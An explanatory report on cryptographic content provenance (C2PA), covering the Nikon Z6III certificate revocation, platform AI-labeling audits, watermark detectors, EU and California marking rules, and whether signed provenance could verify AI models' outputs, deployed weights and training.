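# Can cryptographic provenance for media be extended to AI models and their training?

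## How signed provenance works and what one would want to know about a model

An object's provenance is its history, including who made it, who has held it and what they did to it. Art dealers document it for paintings. For digital files, the main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project that includes more than 300 organizations, institutions and individuals, according to C2PA (2025). Cameras, editing programs and image generators that follow the standard attach a signed record to each file, which a viewer's software can check later. An AI model is also a digital file with a history, but outsiders mostly have to take its developer's word for that history. The question is whether the methods used for photographs could also cover a model, its outputs and its training.

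### The parts of a signed record

A hash is a short fixed-length code that a program computes from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the hash changes too, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible, so matching hashes mean the files are identical. Because the hash depends on the file's exact bits, a photograph that a website re-saves at slightly lower quality has an entirely different hash, even though it may look the same.

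A hash alone does not protect against someone who alters a file and then replaces the hash beside it. Detecting this requires a digital signature, a code that the signer makes with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The signer can sign a short statement containing the photograph's hash instead of signing the whole photograph.

A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular company, device or person. The issuer should check that this is true before signing. For example, C2PA's introduction to its standard explains that the authority that issued the website certificate for c2pa.org first verified that the applicant controlled that domain name. C2PA's records use the same certificate format as websites, X.509.

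Anyone can issue certificates, so a checking tool also needs a trust list of the issuers it accepts. Whether an issuer is trusted therefore always depends on which list is used and who decided what went on it. Browsers and PDF readers have their own lists. C2PA set up a separate one for media, along with a conformance program that holds issuers and the makers of cameras and software to security requirements. Checking tools should also let users add other issuers.

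Certificates expire, and issuers can revoke them early, but a news photograph may need to be verified decades later. A trusted time-stamp is a statement, signed by an independent authority, that the file and its record existed at a given moment. It lets a later checker establish that the certificate was still valid then. Without a time-stamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires. A camera with no internet connection cannot get a time-stamp when it signs, so the standard lets someone add one later, provided the certificate has not yet expired. The time-stamp establishes the latest date the photograph could have been taken, but not the earliest.

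C2PA stores all this in a manifest, which is presented to the public as a Content Credential. A manifest contains assertions, which are individual statements about the file; a claim, which lists the assertions; and a signature over the claim. Two assertions are required. One lists the actions that the signer says were performed on the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other contains the hash that ties the manifest to the file.

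### One photograph, from shutter to viewer

In an example from C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera takes a picture and writes assertions containing information about itself, a thumbnail and the hashes of the image. It lists these assertions in a claim, signs the claim and embeds the manifest in the JPEG file.

An editor then crops the picture, which changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The editing program leaves the camera's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, with a hash of the cropped version and a signature made with the program's own key. C2PA recommends doing this at significant moments, such as an export, and as rarely as possible, because each signature requires computation and sometimes a call to an online service. The new manifest lists the original photograph as an ingredient, meaning an earlier file or input used to make the current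 one. The photograph is a "parent" ingredient; a clip inside a longer video would be a "component", and the prompt behind an AI-generated image an "input".

A reader then opens the published picture in software that supports the standard, which computes the picture's hash and compares it with the hash in the newest manifest. The software checks the signature, follows the certificate back to an issuer on its trust list, and looks at the time-stamp and any revocation information. It also checks the camera's older manifest, but it usually can't compare the camera's hash with the original image because the file doesn't include the uncropped photograph. The editing program made that comparison when it imported the photograph, and C2PA has it write the result into the new manifest, so the reader relies on that program's record of the result.

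### An intact record and a true statement

Under the standard, a manifest is well-formed if its structure is correct, valid if the cryptographic checks also succeed, and trusted if the signer's certificate also leads back to an accepted issuer. For the picture of the flooded street, a trusted result establishes that a particular signer vouched for it and that nobody has changed it since. The signer is normally the camera or the editing program, using a certificate for that product. The core standard does not cover the photographer's identity, although extensions do.

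An intact, signed record can still contain false statements. C2PA writes that provenance information alone cannot tell anyone whether content is "true, accurate or factual", and its specification leaves that judgment to the viewer. A camera pointed at a staged scene, for example, produces a valid manifest. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, compare the system with the papers that accompany an oil painting, and add that C2PA does not set out to determine directly whether content is trustworthy. The standard also treats only the assertions in a field for "created" assertions as the signer's own, and uses a separate field for "gathered" assertions, which the signer merely passes on.

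Even an intact record depends on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification, from December 2025, allows three families of signature algorithm (ECDSA, RSA and Ed25519). None of them is among the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers. C2PA plans to add one of those standards, ML-DSA, once common software libraries support it well. This became more urgent on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether C2PA's current signatures are among them.

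### A model as a file and as a running program

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the architecture, which determines how those numbers act on an input, together define the model. The weights are stored in one or more files, often very large, which a program can hash as it would a photograph. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Inference means running a trained model to produce an output.

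*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) identifies a model by its weights, architecture and training history. They find that the closest thing a model has to an identity document is its model card, a fact sheet in which the developer describes the training data, intended use and test results. The card offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model on a server is the one it describes. They also point out that anyone who holds the weights can copy them and run many instances at once. Two servers with the same weights run the same model in this sense, even if their operators give them different standing instructions and they behave differently.

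Unlike a saved photograph, a model has to run, usually on a machine its users never see, and some further tools address this. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and can report which program it is running. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed report of the software a remote machine has loaded. A transparency log is a public record where a developer can add entries, such as the hash of each new release, but nobody can change or remove existing entries without detection.

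### The same model, slightly different numbers

The same weights and input can give slightly different numbers on different machines, which makes it harder to check a claim about a model by running the model again and comparing the results.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. In that format, 1230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Since each addition rounds, the order of the additions matters. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. When the company summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

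Inference consists of a huge number of such sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many parallel units, and different GPU types divide them differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of seven multiplications, run with identical inputs on three types of Nvidia GPU. With an existing high-precision method, none of the seven gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three. The differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output. They are larger in less precise formats, where they can change which word a language model writes next if two candidates are almost tied. That choice then affects every later word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve combinations of GPU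 type, GPU count and batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary of the results, accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9%, and the outputs of models that reason at length diverged on nearly every problem within about the first hundred tokens (words or pieces of words).

On a shared server, a model's answers vary mainly because the number of requests the machine processes together keeps changing, which changes the order of the sums. The variation is not random noise. Thinking Machines repeated one multiplication a thousand times on a single GPU and got identical bits every time. Engineers can keep the order constant, and when Cooper and colleagues did so, all seven multiplications matched exactly on all three GPU types. According to *DiFR* (2025), a checker can rerun the model once and require an exact match if the hardware and software are also the same, but real services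 often mix GPU types and use their own software. A hash can't identify a near match, because outputs that differ only in the last digit have hashes as different as those of unrelated files.

### Three questions about a model

**Which model produced this output?** Suppose a patient reads a plain-language summary of her scan, and the clinic's website says that a particular, independently tested model wrote it. The summary is like a signed photograph, and the server that ran the model is like the camera. The edit history would cover any changes made before the text reached her, such as a doctor's corrections or an automatic filter. However, a manufacturer designs a camera so that its owner cannot make it sign anything except its own pictures, while the operator of an ordinary server chooses both the software and what that software signs. The clinic's supplier could therefore run a cheaper model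 and put a valid signature on a false statement naming the better one. Copying and pasting the text can also easily separate it from an attached record.

**Which weights has the provider deployed?** A translation agency tests a model over the internet, signs a contract, and some months later finds the translations getting worse. It wants to know whether the provider has switched to a smaller or compressed version without saying so. In the comparison with signed media, the weights file corresponds to the photograph, and the developer's release process, which wrote and signed the file, corresponds to the camera. Later training, compression and format conversion make up the edit history. The parallel is close for someone who downloads the weights, because they can hash the file just as a reader's software hashes a picture. But the agency receives only the model's answers, and a signed hash on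 the developer's website is no evidence of what the provider's machine has loaded. Resubmitting an old sentence wouldn't settle the question either, because a busier server or a different GPU can change the wording even when the weights are the same.

**Did the developer follow the training procedure it claims?** Suppose a school buys a tutoring program whose maker promises it never trained the model on pupils' messages. In this case, the final weights correspond to the photograph, and the training software and the machines it ran on correspond to the camera. The edit history is the sequence of checkpoints, with the data and settings that led from each one to the next.

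The comparison with media fits worst here, because nobody can tell by looking at a file of weights that certain messages played no part in it, whereas someone who doubts a photograph's edit history can still look at the photograph. To support the promise that those messages were not used, a signed list of the training data must be complete, and a signature cannot establish that. C2PA acknowledges that provenance is not always complete, even for pictures.

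The rounding problem is worse when an auditor repeats the training as a test. Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), showed that changing a single bit in a model's starting weights leads to a vastly different model at the end of training. An auditor who followed the maker's procedure exactly on different machines could still get different weights, so a mismatch would not show that the maker had lied.

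## Signed photographs and the Nikon Z6III's revoked certificates

A signing camera is supposed to sign only the pictures it takes. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would also sign pictures it had not taken, and Nikon revoked every certificate that its customers had loaded onto their cameras. This is the most fully documented public failure of a C2PA camera, and much of the record applies to any machine that signs what it produces.

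### Nine days in service

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware version 2.00 for the Z6III, which added the company's first support for C2PA, under the name Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon (2025) aimed the service mainly at media organizations and at creators whose work depends on credibility, and promised that it would let them prove a given photo was taken with a Nikon camera.

To use the feature, a photographer applied through Nikon's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and connected the camera, which then imported a certificate. An outside certificate company issues these certificates, according to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's online manual. With the feature on, the camera added a signed record of the equipment, the date and time, and the photographer. Some shooting functions were unavailable while the feature was on, and pictures edited inside the camera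 received no provenance information.

The limits did not stop Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, from using the one with a certificate to sign an image that came mostly from the one without. The signing camera had captured no meaningful part of the picture, yet the result passed verification, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*. Nikon confirmed a technical problem on September 4 and suspended the service the next day, nine days after launch.

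Horshack's first forgery was a photograph of a screenshot. Over the following weeks, he got the camera to sign an image that wasn't a photograph, an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet. The colors came out wrong, which he attributed to his own unfinished work rather than to any defense in the camera.

Later that month Nikon emailed everyone who had registered to say it would invalidate all the certificates loaded onto cameras between the launch and the suspension. It said that credentials already attached to photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance", and promised to announce on its cloud website when the service would resume. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email.

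More than a year later, the service has not resumed. It was still disabled on August 25, 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), and Stout wrote on December 2 in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that it "has yet to return". Nikon released firmware version 2.01 for the camera in October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists fixes for overexposed bursts and for autofocus failures with older lenses among its changes, but nothing about Content Credentials. None of these reports gives a date or terms for the service's return.

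### A sound signature on outside material

heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that Horshack bypassed the camera's cryptography without breaking it. The hash matched the file, the signature was correct and the certificate was genuine. But the design relied on the assumption that any image data reaching the signing step had come from the camera's own sensor. One of the camera's functions could bring in data from elsewhere, and the camera signed that data like any other picture.

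The image-verification systems that Canon and Nikon sold long before C2PA existed failed in a different way. ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, recovered secret keys from both companies' cameras and could use them to make forgeries on an ordinary computer. In November 2010 it announced that it had broken Canon's system, and published doctored pictures that Canon's verification software accepted as originals, including one of a Soviet flag on the moon. In April 2011 it announced that it had broken Nikon's system too.

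In 2025 the key never left the camera. This makes no difference to someone looking at a forged photograph, but it changes how the problem has to be fixed. Better key storage would have stopped ElcomSoft but not Horshack. However, a forger who relies on a flaw like the Z6III's still needs a camera with a certificate, and every forgery carries that certificate. The issuer can revoke it, which should make all the forgeries fail verification.

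### Why the forgeries kept passing

In practice, many signed photographs still passed verification, partly because cameras could keep signing them. The suspension prevented photographers from loading new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep using it until its owner connected the camera to Nikon's cloud. Connecting it removed the certificate immediately, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. The manual describes the same gap for ordinary revocations, where the camera displays a revoked certificate as valid until it reconnects. An honest owner might not notice the revocation, and a forger has an incentive to stay offline to keep signing.

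The checking tools still had to catch the forgeries, because revoking a certificate changes nothing in the files signed with its key. The signature still matches the picture, and the certificate still traces back to an issuer on the trust list. The revocation appears only in the issuer's records, so a tool has to consult those records or a recent copy. C2PA's open-source software included code for this check, but the available tools did not run it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed. He then asked the developers of c2patool, one of the open-source tools, to make the check standard.

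Software might leave such a check off because it takes time, needs an internet connection, and can reveal to the issuer that somebody is examining a file signed with a particular certificate. A signer can avoid the lookup by attaching the certificate's status to the file, but that status won't show whether the certificate was revoked later. Version 2.2 of C2PA's specification, from May 2025, added a way to attach revocation information to a file after signing, and version 2.3 clarified how tools should handle issuers' replies about a certificate's status. Neither change helps much if the forger is the person passing the file on.

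The timing of a revocation also matters, because C2PA designed its checks to establish whether the certificate was valid and unrevoked when the device signed. This suits the case of a stolen camera, since pictures taken before the theft keep their standing. Nikon's flaw, however, had been there since launch, so some forgeries could predate its discovery, and new firmware would not affect pictures that cameras had already signed. Revoking all the certificates dealt with those forgeries, at least where tools checked, but it also removed the proof from genuine pictures, such as those of a news photographer who had used the feature as intended that week.

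Nikon could not repair all this alone because it controlled only part of the system. It wrote the firmware, but another company issued the certificates and other developers wrote most of the checking tools. Heise's opinion column *Photo news* reports that Nikon switched off verification on its own website for all its cameras, not only the Z6III. Other sites went on accepting the forgeries. The column adds that C2PA probably has no plan for a global recall of certificates. That is a little too harsh, since revocation worked whenever a tool checked for it, but nobody could make every tool check. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. The column also says the damage was probably minor because so few people used the system yet.

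### Where cameras and phones keep their keys

The private key has to sit inside a device that belongs to the user, who may be the very person trying to misuse it.

Leica puts a dedicated signing chip on the camera's main circuit board, while nearly all other makers add signing through firmware, according to The Phoblographer. Leica buyers get the feature with the camera, but Nikon's customers had to apply for a certificate. Sony's customers need a license, which costs $24.99 a year according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, and Canon also charges for activation. Loading credentials after the sale lets the maker replace or remove them over the same connection. According to Nikon's manual, up to ten certificates can be issued, and each new one cancels the last.

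Google (2025) describes a more elaborate arrangement for its Pixel 10 phones, which attach Content Credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app. The phone generates a new key and asks Google's certificate authority to certify it. The authority first checks a hardware-backed report that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app on a secure device. The report does not identify the user. Each key signs only one photograph, so nobody can compare keys to link a picture someone posts anonymously with one they post under their real name. For the same reason, if a particular phone were found to be faulty, nobody could use the keys to identify its earlier photographs.

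The hardware report identifies which program is requesting a certificate, but it would not have exposed the Z6III's flaw, because Horshack's camera was running Nikon's own firmware. A genuine app with a similar flaw would also pass the check. Google cautions that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and on the owner installing the latest security patches.

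The recorded time of capture can also be unreliable. Canon (2026) warns that its cameras take the date and time from their internal clocks, which may be wrong. The system it began offering news organizations in May 2026 adds trusted time-stamps but does not correct the clock. The Pixel 10 has a separate clock in a part of the phone that the user cannot access, and sets it from a trusted source whenever the phone is online. It can then sign its own time-stamps offline, provided the phone stays switched on.

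Sony also tries to check the scene. Its cameras record depth information during the exposure, which can show that the lens was pointing at a three-dimensional subject and not at a screen, although Stout notes that in some conditions the system cannot tell. Protecting the signing key does not stop someone from photographing a fake picture with a genuine camera. The heise columnist considers this a small worry, because an unknown person's photo of a president carries little weight anyway, unlike one from a well-known agency photographer. That is reasonable for a picture desk that knows its photographers, but less so for a stranger's photo on social media. Depth information would also help against imported images only if the camera verified that it came from the same exposure as the picture being signed.

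Outsiders have little evidence about how well most of these designs resist misuse. Canon reports that the news agency Reuters tested two of its camera models and found that they reliably generated provenance data. That result concerns normal use, in which the Z6III also signed photographs without trouble.

### What C2PA now requires of signing products

Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification provided for an official trust list in January 2024, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that until recently the list was unofficial and maintained internally. An interim list was still in use when Nikon launched its service. C2PA froze that list on January 1, 2026, in favor of one it runs under its Conformance Program. Certificates from the interim period work until they expire, and files signed with them stay valid under the older rules. C2PA encourages developers of checking tools to display these files differently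 from those signed under the new list.

The Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the C2PA standard, describes how a product joins the conformance program in its guide *C2PA conformance program*. The applicant signs a legal agreement and describes the product's security, including how it generates and stores keys and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse. Program staff review the application, and C2PA adds successful products to a public list.

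Each signing product also receives a maximum assurance level, which indicates how confident others can be that the claims it signs reflect its intended behavior. Of the two levels, the second requires stricter controls, including hardware protection, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate issuer SSL.com. The Pixel 10's camera app has reached level 2. The issuer writes the level into the certificate, so a checking tool can read it from the photograph. An individual device may get a lower level than the product's maximum.

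The Z6III departed from its "intended behavior", but it is unclear whether the program would have caught the problem. The guide describes evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and a diagram of the Z6III would presumably have shown a camera that signs its own photographs. An owner found the flaw by trying something the designers had not expected. The heise column suggests that manufacturers examine one another's new firmware for such gaps before release, even if that delays a product. This seems a more direct remedy, though competitors would have to share unreleased software.

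The program's trust list does not solve the revocation problem either, because it names certificate issuers, not individual cameras. Products that pass must consult the list, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. C2PA could respond to a faulty camera by removing its issuer, but the issuer's other customers would also lose their trusted status.

### A server in place of the camera

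The supplier of the clinic's scan summaries could store its signing key in a chip that nobody can open. The chip would still sign whatever the server's software sent it, even text that an employee had typed, and the signature would be as valid as the one on the pug photograph. A signed statement about a model's output is therefore only as reliable as the signer's control over the program that runs the model, the weights it loads, and any filter that changes the text before it is signed.

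Controlling what gets signed is harder on a server than in a camera. A camera maker can, at least in principle, connect the signing step directly to the sensor and refuse data from anywhere else. A server has no sensor, and its weights, software and prompts all normally come from outside, so the designers have to identify each of them separately. Nothing in a sentence written by the model distinguishes it from one that somebody pasted in. Remote attestation can help by reporting which program is running, but server hardware has weaknesses too, and a genuine program can contain a flaw, as Nikon's genuine firmware did.

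Withdrawing a certificate should be easier for a server than for a camera, because a server is normally online. Its issuer can supply certificates that last only a day or so and stop renewing them when something goes wrong, whereas a Z6III could keep signing offline until its certificate expired. But the summaries that patients had already saved would present the same difficulty as the photographs. If the flaw had been open for a month, the supplier might have to disown a month of genuine summaries along with the false ones, and a patient would find out only if her software checked.

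## Labels on social platforms and the laws that require them

Most people come across signed pictures and videos on social platforms, where the signed record helps them only if the platform keeps it and shows its contents. Since 2025, journalists have repeatedly tested whether platforms do this, using AI-generated files because the large platforms had promised to read the records in such files and label the files as synthetic. The platforms often failed to. The European Union and California have since made parts of the system compulsory.

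### What the audits found

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI as the issuer. They then posted it on eight platforms using the default settings. Only YouTube added a notice for viewers. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in the video's description, which viewers must click to see. All eight platforms removed the manifest, so nobody could inspect the posted clip's history.

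Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks it put 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labeled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labeled videos made with its own in-app tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

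In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, although the two audits used different files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Whether a post got a label depended on the platform, the tool that made the file and the device used to upload it.

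These failures matter because labels seem to work when people see them. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage that found labeling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake.

### Where the labels get lost

Some generators attach no manifest. In March, Meta's AI tool appeared to add no Content Credentials, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. When the Post ran its test, the version of Sora for software developers also added none. People who want to deceive can choose such a generator, which leaves platforms with no record to read.

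Meta's tool did write a declaration, but in an older format. IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, explains that Meta put it in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field. OpenAI and Google used the same vocabulary inside a signed manifest. LinkedIn read manifests but not the ordinary field, so it labeled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each missed one of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field.

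IPTC recommends that every generator write the declaration in both places. This would probably increase labeling quickly, but it would also encourage platforms to rely on a field that anyone can edit without leaving a trace. Signed manifests were meant to remove that weakness.

Other records are lost during upload, as in the Post's test. A platform that resizes or compresses a video could preserve its history by signing a new manifest, as the photo editor did after cropping the picture. If the platform instead reads the manifest, shows a label and discards the record, viewers have to trust the platform because they can't check the label against the record.

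A platform can also read the record and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. An auditor who looks only at the finished post cannot tell whether this happened, the platform discarded the manifest, or the generator never wrote one.

Many labels rely on the uploader's honesty. For *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) posted an AI image with Content Credentials on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically, but in their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the user chose to add it. Meta has recently relied more on user disclosure. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook is changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabeled AI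 content, and *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram is placing more of the responsibility on creators. A penalty may persuade ordinary users to declare AI content, but a declaration by the person posting a fake is not evidence of its origin.

### Wider adoption and public detectors

The number of companies taking part has grown. TikTok was an ordinary C2PA member at the time of the Post's test, and in July 2026 it announced that it was joining the steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). According to Indicator, platforms and AI companies had applied billions of labels by March. That figure indicates how much content the system handles but doesn't measure how much it misses.

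OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company's generators had passed C2PA's conformance program and that its images would also carry a watermark, to make their provenance records harder to lose. The watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which hides a signal in the image itself through changes too slight for people to notice. It can survive a screenshot or the removal of attached data, either of which loses the manifest, but it holds much less information than a manifest does.

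OpenAI also released a public tool that checks uploaded images for both signals, and extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. The tool recognizes only content from OpenAI.

Google, Meta and TikTok now have public detectors too, and the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, describes the limits of each. Google's detector failed to recognize a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. OpenAI's cannot check video. Meta uses its own watermark instead of SynthID, and cropping can defeat it. In a Reuters analysis summarized by Indicator, Meta's detector missed 22 of 40 Meta AI images that reporters had cropped to between about a third and a half of their original size. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.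 This is a serious weakness because people often crop pictures for innocent reasons.

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for AI content detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool, although new laws required one. Of the detectors they found, only one recognized all of the test images from its own company's generator, which should be much easier than recognizing AI content in general.

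Another kind of detector looks for statistical traces of AI generation and needs no watermark. X is testing automatic tagging of posts that may be AI-generated, according to Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026). Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be around 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but they cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors fell below 70%. They also point out that as a detector improves, people trust it more, so the fakes it misses do more damage.

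### Using a watermark to recover a lost manifest

The Microsoft study examines what a checking tool could determine if a company combined three methods. The company attaches a signed manifest, embeds a watermark containing a reference number, and stores a fingerprint, a short code that, unlike an ordinary hash, usually stays the same after small changes to the picture. Its databases link both the reference number and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest.

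The attached manifest may match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. The watermark may lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that does not, or to an empty place in the database. The tool may also find no watermark or be unable to run the check. The fingerprint check has the same five possible results. Young and colleagues identified 60 combinations that attacks and errors could produce, and classed 20 as high confidence. In those cases, the file is exactly the one the company signed, and nobody has changed the record.

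In 16 of the 20, the attached manifest matches the file, and the other two checks make no difference. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does match. The watermark can therefore help even when someone has replaced the original manifest with a false one. The fingerprint never produces a high-confidence result on its own, because two different pictures can share a fingerprint. The study suggests leaving it to forensic investigators who can compare the pictures by eye.

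Some combinations are far more common than others, so the 20 out of 60 is not a success rate. The researchers expect most files to have no usable record of any kind until more companies adopt C2PA.

The backup is also less reliable for compressed pictures. If a platform strips the manifest but leaves the picture unchanged, the watermark can restore the full record with high confidence. If the platform also compresses the picture, the watermark may survive, but the hash will not match. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change was harmless compression or an edit that altered the picture's meaning, so the study rates the result as low confidence.

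Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results. This is sensible for checking whether a news photograph is unaltered, but it seems too strict for the simpler question of whether an AI tool was involved, because a compressed AI image would lose its label even though its watermark was still readable. OpenAI's tool reports the watermark in such cases, but it can be wrong if someone forges a watermark, which Young and colleagues consider difficult but possible. Skilled attackers can also remove watermarks, in some experiments with hardly any loss of quality.

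### Accurate records that mislead

Some attacks succeed without breaking cryptography or putting a false statement in the record. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph of a massacre. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform reduces that record to the word "AI", viewers may conclude that the massacre never happened. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, because it makes authentic material look synthetic. It exploits the assumption that a short label conveys how much AI was involved. They propose showing viewers which region changed, along with a small copy of the original when one is available.

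A signature from a stolen device certificate can also make an AI image look like a photograph. The checking tool then has to detect that the certificate is no longer valid, a step that caused problems in the response to Nikon's faulty camera. In another of the study's examples, someone changes the unsigned date on a genuine picture so that an old disaster appears to be happening now. A tool that ignores unsigned metadata would not repeat the false date.

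More detail would help a careful viewer, but it is unclear how many people scrolling through a feed would look at it. The study leaves that question to later research and proposes that platforms at least let users download the complete manifest, so that fact-checkers can examine it elsewhere.

### Why offline devices are harder to trust

The high-confidence results also depend on where the signing happens. For all 60 combinations, the study assumes that a company generates and signs the file in its own data center, where the administrators want the service to work and others can trust them to run it safely. On a personal computer, the owner can usually alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Protecting the signing key in hardware does little to stop an unauthorized program from using the key.

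Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device, such as a camera, cannot provide high-confidence provenance. Phones do better because they can detect whether the owner has removed the system's protections and, as on the Pixel 10, confirm that the app is genuine. Personal computers are the hardest case, and securing them would require developers to redesign most applications. For cameras, Young and colleagues recommend secure hardware and certificates that carry C2PA's assurance levels. They do not suggest excluding offline devices, because people recording events in dangerous places may have no internet connection or good reasons not to use one.

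The assumption about administrators is reasonable for Microsoft's image generator if the viewer trusts Microsoft. It does not help the patient with the scan summary, because that server's administrators work for the supplier whose claim she wants to check.

### What the EU and California require of AI outputs

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. According to European Commission guidance, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Organizations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility.

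California's AI Transparency Act initially covered companies that provide generative AI, and an amendment signed in October 2025 extended it to platforms and device makers. According to Young and colleagues, providers must put a hidden disclosure in all AI-generated or altered content and offer users a visible one. The hidden disclosure includes details such as the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the creation date. Providers must also offer a public detection tool.

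The duties start at different times:

| Date | Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU, Article 50 | Providers of new AI systems, and organizations using AI systems | Providers mark outputs; users disclose deepfakes and some text |
| August 2, 2026 | California | Generative AI providers with at least 1 million users | Add disclosures and offer a detector |
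| December 2, 2026 | EU, Article 50 | Providers of systems already on the market by August 2 | Mark outputs |
| January 2027 | California | Large platforms, and sites that host AI systems | Platforms keep and display provenance data; hosts stop knowingly offering systems that add no disclosure |
| February 2, 2027 | EU code of practice | Providers that have signed it | Make watermark detectors interoperable |
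| January 1, 2028 | California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users a hidden disclosure in what they record |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page confirms the two dates for Article 50. The later one comes from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Content in circulation before August 2 needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt. A provider that breaks the marking rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

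The AI Act does not prescribe a technique, but the code of practice published in June 2026 is more specific. The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, and Indicator counts 82 that signed the section for providers.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that providers will in practice need at least two layers of marking, digitally signed and time-stamped metadata and a watermark. IPTC observes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the metadata requirement, though the code doesn't name it. Free-form text cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens doesn't need even that. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter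 #109*, reports that Anthropic has also set out how it will mark text from its Claude models, and that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Young and colleagues are doubtful about text watermarks because paraphrasing can remove them and short passages produce many errors.

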